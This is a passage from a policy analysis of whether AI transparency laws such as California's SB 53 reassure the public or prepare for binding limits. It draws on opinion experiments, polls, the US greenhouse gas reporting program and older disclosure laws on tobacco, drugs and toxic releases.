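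Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry takes part. They found no effect in the full sample, and a fall of less than 2 points among people who passed a check that they had taken in the description. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that mild measures make the public complacent. It is unclear why the effect shrank so much, but people may have heard so many corporate pledges by then that one more meant little. The replication covered only the public, so it did not retest the original findings about activists and officials.

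Corporate action can also raise support for a law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, examined what happens when companies adopt a politically contested practice, such as selling cage-free eggs, and legislators then consider requiring it. Their two studies found that a company's announcement could increase public support for the law, although the effect depended on people's politics. Kim and colleagues, in what seems to be a summary of this work, describe the increase as moderate and strongest among conservatives.

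In those studies, the law would have required what the companies were already doing. The equivalent in AI would be a developer holding back a dangerous model and a bill then requiring others to do the same. Anthropic did something like the first part in April 2026, when it limited access to its Claude Mythos model, which can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to a vetted group of defenders. Publishing a safety framework is a weaker signal, because it doesn't show that a release ban is workable.

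The most realistic test took place in Switzerland, shortly before a referendum on a climate law. Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) offered some members of a representative sample of 2,051 people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund. The offer did not reduce support for a law, even though people who had invested might have felt less need for one. The published version, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), measured voting intentions and political donations. A replication in the United Kingdom gave similar results, and the estimates suggested, if anything, a modest increase in support.

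A draft of the same work, *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (2023), adds that participants seemed to overestimate how much good the fund would do. This complicates the finding about candour, because an exaggerated belief in the mild measure apparently wasn't enough to cause crowding out among the Swiss investors. They may have already learned what the law was for from a referendum campaign, whereas participants in the carbon tax experiments were introduced to both policies in a few minutes. Another possible reason is that investing in a fund is a private choice, while the nudge was a rival government policy.

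### How far the results carry over to AI laws

No experiment appears to have told people about an AI disclosure law and then measured their support for a binding limit. This section therefore has to rely on the environmental results, which apply to SB 53 better in some respects than in others.

Malhotra's experiments tested voluntary programmes, whereas SB 53 is compulsory, which might make crowding out worse. Voluntary programmes reduced officials' demand for regulation mainly when nearly every company joined, and a law brings in every company it covers. Before SB 53, advocates of regulation could point to developers that had published nothing. That argument is now weaker, even if the frameworks are no better.

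The green energy nudge is closer to a transparency law in one way, since it was also a legal duty on companies. But the strict measure in that study was a tax that participants would have paid themselves, and the researchers thought people favored the nudge partly to avoid that cost. A release ban would affect most voters less directly. It is hard to tell whether this would reduce crowding out, because stressing the cost of the tax did not enlarge the effect, while making the tax sound cheaper removed it.

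A more serious gap is that every mild measure in these experiments was good news, either a company's promise or a programme with a modest benefit, and none went on to produce new information. A reporting law does, and some of that information may be alarming. If California's first summary of incidents, due from January 2027, described several narrow escapes, the public would learn of SB 53 and of the danger together. The claim that transparency laws lay the groundwork for binding limits depends on this happening, and none of these experiments tested it.

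Survey answers are also weak evidence of how a legislature would vote. If support for a measure fell 10 points from 78%, a majority would still favour it. Officials' views probably matter more, and the drop of about 11 points in their support is the best experimental evidence for the substitution claim. But roughly three-quarters of the officials in that survey worked in local government and only 13% at state level, and about 9% of those invited completed it. The questions were about tuna and plastic wrap, and the officials had no lobbyists, party leaders or constituents to consider when answering.

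Researchers could test the AI case fairly cheaply. They could give one group an accurate description of SB 53, give a second group the same description plus a plain statement that the law does not stop a dangerous release, and tell a third group nothing about it. On a 0-to-100 scale, detecting a shift as small as the one Kim and colleagues found would take about 770 people in each group. Adding a fourth group that read a worrying incident report would also test the claim that transparency laws prepare the way for binding limits.

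### Polls before and after the transparency laws

Among opinion data on AI, *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters, comes closest to showing crowding out. In the survey, 57% preferred a ban on local data centres to data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% preferred the same ban to data centres with guardrails. Similarly, respondents preferred a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the temporary ban by 66% to 21%.

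Much of this follows from the question format. Respondents could choose only one option, so anyone who liked both the guardrails and the ban had to drop one of them. Participants in the carbon tax experiments didn't have to make that choice. The milder option was also much stronger than SB 53, because it required companies to build in protections against bioweapons and loss of human control, which would count as a binding limit. The survey therefore shows that many people who back a ban would settle for strict standards, but it didn't measure whether they would settle for reporting requirements.

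Other answers suggest that they might not. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They also preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, whereas SB 53 leaves developers to write their own. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries that asked people to choose between designs for AI regulation, also found that respondents on average favoured government over private authority. However, Brazilians leaned slightly toward self-regulation, and respondents in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

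If SB 53 and its successors had reassured the American public, support for strict rules should have fallen after September 2025, but the polls show no fall. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes an AI Policy Institute poll from before SB 53 became law, in which 73% supported mandatory safety measures and 7% preferred no regulation. In June 2026 the figures were 78% and 8%. However, the earlier question included a stricter demand, approval by a government board before release, and this alone could account for the five-point difference.

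Other polls are even harder to compare. A week after Newsom signed SB 53, Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reported that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them. The following June, 71% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey supported mandatory safety testing before release. The eight-point difference is weak evidence of crowding out because proving a system safe and testing it are different requirements. Demand Progress was also campaigning for regulation at the time.

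The polls suggest that companies' promises reassure few people. After leading developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023, Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* found that most Americans supported the commitments but many did not trust technology companies to develop AI responsibly. By June 2026, only 9% of adults thought the rules AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). A state law may reassure people more than a company's pledge, but *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) gives no sign that confidence in government makes people think strict rules unnecessary. It found that people who trusted the government more were more supportive of both softer and stronger AI rules, though this is only a correlation.

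Stable support is only weak evidence against the substitution claim, because we can't tell from a poll what support would have been without the laws. AI systems became much more capable between the two dates, and news such as the restriction of Claude Mythos could have raised support enough to hide a drop among people the laws had reassured. Most people in these national samples live outside California and New York, and many have probably never heard of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Asking Californians whether they knew about SB 53 would help a little, though people who follow AI legislation differ from those who don't in many other ways.

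Polls also count a person who mildly favours a release ban the same as one who would campaign for it. The forestalling models are about whether people organize, and a transparency law could persuade donors and advocacy groups to turn to other issues without changing public opinion. It could also affect legislators, and none of these polls included them.

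## The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program as a test case

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP) offers a long record of what a legislature does in the years after it passes a reporting law, which polls cannot show. Congress ordered the program in 2007 without limiting anyone's emissions. Since then, Congress, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Supreme Court have repeatedly had to decide whether limits should follow. Most of the limits they considered either failed or were adopted and later reversed.

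### How the program works

The GHGRP began as a rider, an instruction attached to a spending bill that President George W. Bush signed in December 2007. The rider directed EPA to require emissions reports "above appropriate thresholds in all sectors of the economy". EPA published the reporting rule on October 30, 2009. It based the rule on section 114 of the Clean Air Act, which gives it a general power to demand information, and said it could have acted without the rider. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) recounts this history and proposes to end most of the program.

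The rule generally applies to sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. (This unit converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) equates this threshold to roughly the emissions from the energy 2,200 homes use. Suppliers of fuels and industrial gases also report the emissions their products will release. The sites that report their own emissions account for about half the national total, and adding the suppliers raises coverage to 85–90%, according to EPA figures cited in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021).

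About 8,200 facilities, suppliers and carbon dioxide injection sites now report. EPA estimates that reporting costs them $303 million a year, of which oil and gas companies pay $256 million. The 2009 rule also covered manure management, but Congress has barred EPA from spending money to collect those reports.

The simplest way to estimate an ordinary boiler's emissions is to multiply the fuel burned by a standard factor. The largest units must continuously measure the emissions leaving the stack, which Tomar says has a fixed cost of $25,000 to $75,000. Companies certify their own reports, and no outside auditor has to check them. EPA's software flags likely errors as a company enters its figures, and EPA then runs further electronic checks and can question anything odd. EPA could fine a company up to $37,500 a day for failing to report or falsifying a report, but it had never taken enforcement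 action under the program when Tomar wrote.

Measurement began in January 2010, and the first reports were due in September 2011. EPA published the figures on January 11, 2012, and anyone can now download them or look them up on an interactive map.

### What happened to limits

Putting a price on emissions had considerable support when Congress ordered the program, and Tomar describes the program's main goal as collecting data for such a policy. In June 2008, six months after the rider, a Senate bill to cap emissions received 48 votes to 36 in a procedural vote, short of the 60 it needed to proceed. On June 26, 2009, the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 to 212. It would have capped emissions from most of the economy, let companies trade permits, and cut the covered emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. The Senate never voted on it, and Senate leaders gave up on a cap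 in July 2010.

EPA could also act without a new law. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In December 2009 EPA issued its endangerment finding, a formal judgment that these gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding required EPA to regulate emissions from new vehicles and prepared the way for limits on power plants. EPA based the finding on climate science, since no company had yet filed a report under the GHGRP.

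The Clean Power Plan followed in 2015 and aimed to cut carbon dioxide from power plants to 32% below the 2005 level by 2030, partly by shifting generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, before any limit took effect, and the first Trump administration repealed it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court ruled that Congress had not clearly authorized limits based on shifting generation in this way. The majority pointed out that Congress had repeatedly rejected cap-and-trade bills, including Waxman-Markey. Congress's failure to pass a cap therefore helped to defeat a limit in court, and the quality of EPA's data made no difference.

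EPA tried again in 2024 with standards based on capturing carbon at the power plants themselves. On September 14, 2026, EPA (2026) announced the repeal of most of these standards and proposed to rescind all remaining greenhouse gas standards for power plants. EPA (2026) argued in a fact sheet that the standards relied on technology that would not be available at the necessary scale and pace. In February, it had rescinded the endangerment finding and the vehicle standards because, in its view, the Clean Air Act does not authorize it to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles.

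### The methane charge

Congress based one measure directly on the reports. In the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Congress told EPA to charge oil and gas companies for methane emissions above set thresholds. The charge applied to facilities that reported more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent under the GHGRP, and EPA would calculate it from the methane they reported. The rate was $900 a tonne for 2024, rising to $1,500 for 2026. The owner of a gas field that reported 1,200 tonnes of methane against a threshold of 200 would owe $900,000 for 2024.

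The charge put a price on emissions but did not cap them, so a company could pay and keep leaking. It is still the clearest federal example for the claim that transparency laws prepare the way for binding limits. Congress did not have to invent a way to identify the companies or count their emissions, because it could refer to a reporting rule that already did both.

But Congress did not think the existing figures were good enough to base a charge on. The same law ordered EPA to revise oil and gas reporting so that the charge would rest on "empirical data" and reflect total methane emissions. EPA finished the revision in May 2024, more than a decade after the first reports. Here Congress decided to charge companies first, and that decision led to better reporting.

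Congress postponed the charge before anyone had to pay it. In November 2024, EPA issued a rule for collecting it. On March 14, 2025, President Trump signed a resolution cancelling that rule (EPA fact sheet, 2026). The first filings would have been due that September, according to EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*. The resolution left the charge itself in the statute, but on July 4, 2025, Congress postponed it to emissions from 2034 onward.

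### The proposal to end reporting

The lack of limits then became an argument against requiring the reports. In September 2025, EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories. The proposal would also drop gas distribution from the remaining category, oil and gas, and suspend reporting for the rest of that category until 2034.

EPA argues that section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets it collect information only to carry out the Act. Because it has not written greenhouse gas standards for most of the industries that report and does not plan to, it concludes that it has no authority to make them report every year. If a court disagreed, EPA would argue that the power is discretionary and that it no longer wants to use it. EPA says that if it needs data for a future standard, it could send the relevant companies a targeted request.

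This should worry people who defend SB 53 as preparation for later rules. An official who opposes those rules can point out that nobody has used the reports and propose to stop collecting them. The only reports EPA accepts it must eventually resume collecting are those from oil and gas operations subject to the methane charge, because Congress wrote that duty into the Clean Air Act. The postponed charge is protecting the reporting duty, which is the reverse of what the groundwork claim predicts. SB 53 is somewhat safer than the GHGRP because California's legislature put the reporting duties in a statute, which a governor can't undo by changing a rule.

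EPA has not yet decided on the proposal, but it has twice postponed the reports. Companies' 2025 figures were originally due on March 31, 2026. EPA moved the deadline to October 30, by which time it expected to have ended the requirement, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. The National Association of Manufacturers had asked for a delay, according to its article *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*. On October 8, EPA (2026) postponed the deadline again, to March 10, 2027.

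EPA also failed to release its annual national emissions inventory two years in a row, and researchers at the University of Maryland produced one instead, according to Lyon (2026) in *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas*, written for the Environmental Defense Fund.

Some of the companies that report want to keep the system. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026), an article for the campaigning website DeSmog, describes oil and gas companies trying to weaken methane reporting while saving the federal system they rely on. If that is right, fifteen years of reporting did create a constituency for keeping the reports, but not for adding limits.

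### What disclosure did to emissions

EPA told Utility Dive that the GHGRP has "no material impact on improving human health and the environment". Two studies suggest, however, that publishing the figures cut emissions by about 7% or 8% at the plants and factories that reported.

Yang and colleagues studied 2,055 power plants that burn coal, oil or gas, using data from 2004 to 2018. They compared how emissions changed after 2010 at plants that had to report under the GHGRP and at plants that did not. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Reporting plants cut their carbon dioxide per unit of electricity by about 7% relative to the others. In other versions of the analysis, the reduction ranged from roughly 4% to 10%. Officials had already collected these plants' emissions data for years, but the data were hard to find and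 use, so the study mostly measures the effect of making existing information more visible.

The main doubt is whether the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Gas became cheap during these years, and by 2019 the power industry had already beaten the Clean Power Plan's 2030 target without the plan. Coal and oil plants that reported were more likely to change their main fuel than those that did not. Yang and colleagues reasonably ask why cheap gas would affect a coal plant just above the reporting threshold more than a similar one just below it, but their main comparison also includes plants far from the threshold. A quarter of the observations come from plants that generated about 500 megawatt-hours a year or less, an output closer to a backup generator's than a power station's. A large coal plant had much more to gain from switching to gas than plants this small.

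Companies also seem to have shifted emissions to plants that did not report. When a company owned both reporting and non-reporting plants, emission rates at the non-reporting ones rose by 25% to 56% relative to plants owned by companies that reported nothing. Yang and colleagues found no fall in the average rate across all of a company's plants. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) summarizes the study as showing that emissions fell at large plants, but the study measured emissions per unit of electricity, which can fall while a plant's total emissions rise.

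I put less weight on the company-wide result than on the result for individual plants. Only about 50 of the 744 company-level observations (7%) come from companies with no reporting plant, so the comparison group is tiny. The margin of error is wide enough to include a company-wide fall of around 5%. The plants that did not report were also mostly small, so a large rise in their emission rates may have added few tonnes. When Yang and colleagues removed the suspect plants from the comparison, the fall at reporting plants was still 6.4%.

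Tomar compared US facilities, most of which had not disclosed their greenhouse gas emissions before, with Canadian facilities, which had been disclosing theirs since 2004. After EPA published its first figures in 2012, emissions from the US facilities fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. Companies did not achieve this just by producing less or moving work abroad, and they increased their capital spending, which suggests that they invested in cleaner equipment.

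Measuring emissions and reporting them privately seems to have had no effect. Facilities started measuring in 2010 and filed their first reports with EPA in 2011, but Tomar found no significant fall in emissions until the figures became public. This finding is less certain than the 7.9%, because Tomar had to estimate what the facilities emitted in 2008 and 2009. The finding is discouraging for the parts of SB 53 that send incident reports and summaries of internal risks confidentially to a state office.

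Tomar argues that managers cut emissions because they compared their own with their competitors'. Facilities that emitted more than their peers for the same output tended to make larger cuts afterwards. This pattern appeared only when Tomar used figures that competitors could have seen at the time. The spread of emissions within industries also narrowed by 20–31%.

The two studies disagree about why managers responded to disclosure. Yang and colleagues credit shareholders, because plants owned by companies in the S&P 500 stock index cut their emission rates by a further 11%. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public, but did find larger cuts at facilities in states whose senators favoured action on climate change. If managers were trying to avoid a future law, disclosure worked partly because they thought limits might follow. In that case, people who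 want only transparency would make it less effective if they succeeded in ruling out limits.

If the 7.9% reduction Tomar found applied to all 3.2 billion tonnes that facilities reported for 2010, emissions would fall by about 250 million tonnes a year, or 4% of the national total. The true figure could be very different, since the largest emitters may not have responded like the average facility, but this gives a rough value for the share of harm that disclosure removes by itself. In the earlier example with three years available, a transparency law was worth accepting if that share was above about 5%, so with an effect of this size the decision would be close.

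### Did reporting take the place of a cap?

The order of events fits poorly with the claim that reporting takes the place of limits. The House passed its cap a year and a half after Congress ordered reporting, so the rider did not stop a majority there from voting for a limit. Waxman-Markey also provided for a federal registry of emissions, which suggests that its drafters saw reporting as part of a cap rather than an alternative to one.

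A senator could still have argued in 2010 that Congress should wait for the first reports, due in 2011. Tomar lists the usual explanations for the collapse of emissions pricing, including unemployment after the financial crisis, lobbying by large emitters, growing partisanship and the Obama administration's turn to health care and financial regulation, but does not mention waiting for data. This is weak evidence that the coming reports did not delay legislation, since the list is one footnote in an accounting paper. A better test would be to search the Senate hearings and speeches of 2009 and 2010 for members who gave the coming reports as a reason to delay.

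Even if a few did, the cap would very probably have failed. It needed 60 votes in the Senate, and senators from coal and manufacturing states had strong reasons to oppose it whether or not factories reported their emissions. Republicans then won the House in November 2010, which ended any realistic chance of passing a cap for several years.

This also makes the GHGRP a weaker test than it first appears. If a cap had no chance of passing, reporting could not have taken its place, and we can learn little from the case about what happens when a strict law could pass. Reporting may also have had a reassuring effect after 2012, once companies had published their figures and made modest cuts. In the forestalling models, such cuts reduce demand for a law, but with the House opposed to any cap, a fall in demand would have had no observable effect.

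### Did any limit depend on the data?

The groundwork claim does better here, though most of the important limits did not need the GHGRP.

| Measure | Use of GHGRP data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Waxman-Markey cap (2009) | None, because reports began in 2011 | No Senate vote |
| Vehicle standards (from 2010) | None needed, because carmakers reported separately | Rescinded in February 2026 |
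| Clean Power Plan (2015) | Little needed, because power plants already reported carbon dioxide | Never took effect |
| Oil and gas and landfill standards (2016) | EPA analysed the data while writing them | EPA is reconsidering its current oil and gas rule |
| Phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons (2020) | EPA uses the data to inform it | Allowance system still running in October 2026 |
| Methane charge (2022) | Supplied the emissions on which companies would pay | Postponed to 2034 |
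| Power plant standards (2024) | EPA analysed data on carbon capture and storage | Mostly repealed in September 2026 |

EPA's own 2025 proposal is the source for most of the uses in the table, and EPA had an incentive to play them down. EPA acknowledges that it analysed GHGRP data when it wrote its 2016 and 2024 standards, but says it could have got the same information in other ways. That is probably true of some standards, but a targeted request takes time, and a single survey would not show whether an industry's emissions had been rising or falling over the past ten years.

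The phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, is the best case for the groundwork claim. A December 2020 law orders an 85% cut in their production and use by 2036, which EPA carries out by issuing fewer allowances over time. GHGRP data help EPA administer this binding cap. But the law passed with the support of chemical manufacturers that sold substitutes, much as DuPont profited from the end of chlorofluorocarbons, and that support explains why Congress passed it better than the data do.

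For most other emissions, the main obstacle was politics rather than a lack of information, and Pahle and colleagues' model predicts that data will not help much in that case. The GHGRP gave EPA years of figures on almost every large US emitter, but those figures could not win the missing Senate votes or convince the Supreme Court that Congress had authorized the Clean Power Plan.

Governments can also remove limits after passing them. EPA proposed changes to its oil and gas climate rule on October 29, 2026, and is taking comments until December 18, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026). An argument that uses the methane charge as evidence that reporting leads to limits also has to account for the charge's postponement. California, by contrast, added a cap to its own emissions reporting rule, so federal politics explains at least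 part of the national record.

### Why AI is harder to measure

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, and engineers agree on how to count emissions. An outsider can check a power plant's report by multiplying the fuel it burned by that fuel's standard emission factor, about 229 pounds of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units for hard coal and 117 for natural gas. Yang and colleagues did this for the plants they studied and found a smaller fall of about 4%. Nobody can do a similar calculation to check an AI developer's report that its model gives no useful help with a biological weapon.

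The official measure involves some choices. EPA used to multiply methane by 25 to convert it to carbon dioxide equivalent, and under a rule it issued in 2024 it now multiplies by 28. For a site that leaks the same 900 tonnes of methane a year, the change raised the total from 22,500 tonnes to 25,200, which moved the site above the usual reporting threshold. But the multiplier is public and the same for every site, whereas under SB 53 each developer chooses its own tests and danger thresholds.

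Methane leaks are the GHGRP's closest parallel to the problem of measuring AI risk. They are intermittent and hard to detect, and oil and gas companies bear most of the program's cost. Better instruments can measure a leak's true size, but the danger from an AI model also depends on who uses it, how well its safeguards hold and what people could already do without it.

The comparison between competitors that Tomar describes would be much harder without a common measure. A factory manager can see that a rival emits half as much for the same output, but a developer that reads a rival's safety report may find a different test with a different pass mark, and learn little about which model is more dangerous. SB 53 also covers too few large developers for researchers to measure its effect the way they measured the GHGRP's effect on thousands of factories.

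A utility could shift emissions out of view by burning dirtier fuel at a plant below the reporting threshold, and an AI developer could easily do something similar. To avoid public scrutiny, it could keep a risky model for internal use, for which SB 53 requires only a confidential summary of any risk assessment.

Emissions can also be added together across companies, so a legislature can set a national total, divide it into permits and let companies trade them, and an average cut of 8% is useful. In AI, a single release might cause most of the harm, and moderate improvements at the other developers would not prevent it. Congress could calculate the methane charge from companies' reports because they all reported the same quantity. To base a release ban on developers' reports, legislators would first have to decide what quantity developers should report.

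## Other disclosure laws and what came after them

The GHGRP is only one program, and for most of its history Congress was too divided over climate change to pass many limits. Five other American cases, some much older, allow a comparison. In each, lawmakers required warnings, labels, reports or research about a danger. Some kind of limit came later in four of the cases and in the same law in the fifth.

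These cases can't show how often disclosure leads to limits. They are well known partly because something came of them, and historians seldom write about reporting laws that led nowhere. The cases are more useful for understanding what sped limits up and what held them back.

| First measure | What it produced | Limit that followed | Gap | Immediate trigger | Help or hindrance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
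| Cigarette labelling (1965) | A warning on each pack | Ban on broadcast advertising; federal power over the product (2009) | About 5 years; 44 years | Expiry of a temporary bar; a compromise with the largest company | Mostly hindrance, through the bar on other rules |
| Drug labelling (1906) | Accurate labels listing dangerous ingredients | Safety review (1938); proof that drugs work (1962) | 32 years; 56 years | A mass poisoning; thalidomide | Slow help, through the agency it empowered |
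| Toxics Release Inventory (1986) | Factories' yearly releases | Standards for 189 air pollutants (1990) | 4 years | Rewriting of the Clean Air Act | Help |
| Acid rain research (1980) | Government science, with no company reports | Cap on power plants' sulphur dioxide (1990) | 10 years | The same rewriting | Probably some delay, disputed help |
| California's AB 32 (2006) | Companies' greenhouse gas emissions | Statewide limit in the same law; permit market (2013) | None; 7 years | None needed after the law passed | Help in running the limit |

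### Cigarette warnings

Bommasani and colleagues cite the one-line cigarette warning as a weak response to the evidence on smoking. That warning replaced a stronger proposal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had planned to require warnings on packs and in print advertisements. Congress asked it to wait and then required them only on packs, according to the encyclopedia entry *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*. The first proposed texts mentioned cancer, heart disease and death. Industry pressure reduced this to "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", according to *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*.

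The law also barred any government body from requiring a different health statement on a pack, or any health statement in advertisements for properly labelled cigarettes, according to the text reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009). The bar on the FTC's advertising rules lasted until June 1969. Friedman, writing for History.com, says the tobacco industry's overall strategy was to get Congress to override the agencies. The historian Allan Brandt told Friedman that the rules were "very weak" but showed that the political system could regulate a powerful industry.

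Congress returned to the subject because of the expiry date. Time's *Cigarettes and Society* called the approaching deadline Congress's immediate task, and in May 1969 the FTC proposed a warning in advertisements. Congress responded with a second law that strengthened the warning on packs and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. The law also blocked the FTC's advertising warning for another two years and barred states, with no end date, from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising or promotion. The broadcast ban was the first real limit, and it therefore came with a much wider bar on other regulation than the original warning had.

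Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argue that the 1965 law protected the industry for half a century by blocking state and local controls on advertising and giving companies the defence in court that smokers had been warned. They think even the broadcasting ban was a mistake, because it ended both cigarette advertisements and the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had to carry to balance them. These messages had more effect than the advertisements did.

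Much of this damage came from the second law. In 1992 the Supreme Court read the 1965 version as blocking only rules that required particular warnings, but a group of justices held that the 1969 version also blocked some smokers' lawsuits. The Court later relied on the 1969 wording to strike down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. None of the other four cases contains such direct evidence of a disclosure law blocking a limit.

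The warnings may have done less harm than the bar. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bar left states free to stop sales to minors and to restrict smoking in public places. Limits did advance where the bar didn't apply. Congress banned smoking on short flights in 1988 and on all flights to and from the United States by 2000, despite fierce opposition from the industry. If warnings had convinced people that the government had dealt with smoking, progress should have stalled there too. But the comparison is imperfect, because smoke on a plane harms people who never chose to smoke, which makes a ban easier to defend.

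In 2009, Congress finally gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco products, including the power to order cuts in nicotine levels, but not to zero. The same law repealed the bar on state advertising rules but newly barred states from setting their own product standards. Glantz and colleagues worried that companies would use the phrase "FDA regulated" to repair their image.

Glantz and colleagues argue that the tobacco industry was vulnerable, quoting a 1963 letter in which a tobacco company's public relations director described a "grave crisis". The letter shows that the industry was afraid, but not that Congress had the votes to pass a binding limit in 1965. The law it passed that year did clearly displace the FTC's rule requiring a warning in advertisements, but that was also a disclosure rule.

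### Drug labels

Congress considered nearly 100 food and drug bills between 1879 and 1906 before it passed one. FDA's *Part I*, the opening of a history on the agency's website, explains that the 1906 act relied on accurate labels rather than approval before sale. Labels had to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. A medicine could depart from the official standards of strength and purity as long as the label said how. Similarly, SB 53 lets a developer choose its own danger thresholds as long as it publishes them. But the 1906 act went beyond disclosure. It also banned harmful additives in food and let the government seize unlawful products and prosecute the people responsible.

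As early as 1911, the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended the act the next year to cover such claims, but officials had to prove the manufacturer intended to defraud buyers, and they lost several cases over worthless products.

By the 1930s the agency was campaigning to replace its own law. FDA's *Part II* describes an exhibit of products that were legal under the 1906 act, including a useless diabetes cure, an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman, and a tonic containing radium. A reporter named the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors". Even so, a stronger bill stalled in Congress for five years.

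In autumn 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Ballentine (1981) describes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* how a Tennessee company made it by dissolving a useful drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but had not tested its toxicity, which the law did not require. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol, and the company would have broken no law if it had used the word "solution" instead.

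The 1938 act required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The poisoning sped up the pending bill and led Congress to add the section on new drugs. The old law also contributed, by giving the agency a field force and years of evidence about what labelling had failed to prevent. Nearly all of the 239 inspectors and chemists in that force searched for the elixir, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

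Similarly, in 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill was losing momentum when news arrived that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Kefauver alerted the press to revive the bill. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had held up thalidomide's approval by asking for more evidence of safety, but the manufacturer had already supplied the drug to about 20,000 Americans through doctors taking part in trials.

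The resulting law tightened control of such trials. It also made manufacturers prove that their drugs worked. That requirement would not have kept thalidomide, an effective sedative, off the market, but the disaster helped it pass. Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict this, because a crisis helps whichever proposal is ready.

The new requirement had drawbacks as well as benefits. The FDA later judged that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. Approvals of new drugs fell from an average of 46 a year to 16 in the following decade, and critics argued that the law raised prices and held back useful medicines.

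The history supports the groundwork claim better than the substitution claim, although people had to die before the groundwork was useful. A supporter of the substitution claim could argue that labelling delayed safety review, since Congress left the main structure of the 1906 act alone for 32 years. But Congress had also taken 27 years to pass any general food and drug law, when it had no existing law to reassure it.

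### The Toxics Release Inventory

The inventory also began after a disaster, the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed more than 2,000 people. Two years later Congress passed a law on chemical emergencies and added a requirement that manufacturers report their routine toxic releases. Graham and Miller (2001) recount in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* that neither EPA nor most environmental groups showed much interest, because publishing information seemed weak compared with pollution limits. Manufacturers did take an interest, and they succeeded in narrowing the requirement. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Toxic Releases to Reduce Pollution* says they kept the use of toxic chemicals out of the reports and won the right to estimate their releases by methods they could change without notice.

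In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman estimated releases to the air at 80 million pounds, and industry called this "environmental paranoia". The first national figures, which EPA (1989) announced in April 1989, showed that companies had reported 2.7 billion pounds for 1987, more than thirty times his estimate.

Congress passed a limit the next year. Under the earlier air toxics program, EPA had regulated only seven pollutants. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act listed 189 and ordered EPA to set standards for each industry that emitted them, based on the best controls already demonstrated in that industry. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* cites the 2.7 billion pounds to show the size of the problem. According to EPA's *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990), the agency's administrator urged Congress to pass the bill when EPA released the second year's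 figures in October 1990.

This is the clearest case of reports helping to produce a limit. The companies' own figures were much worse than expected, and officials had them while a bill was pending. The figures did not create the bill, which also dealt with smog and acid rain and had the president's support. Graham and Miller say only that the bill "derived strength" from the figures, which seems about right.

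The inventory is better known for the fall in reported releases. From 1988 to 1999, reported releases of chemicals that were on the list for the whole period fell by 46%. They fell by 37% in the first five years and only 10% in the next five. The Center for American Progress, which favours disclosure, puts the fall by 2004 at 57%.

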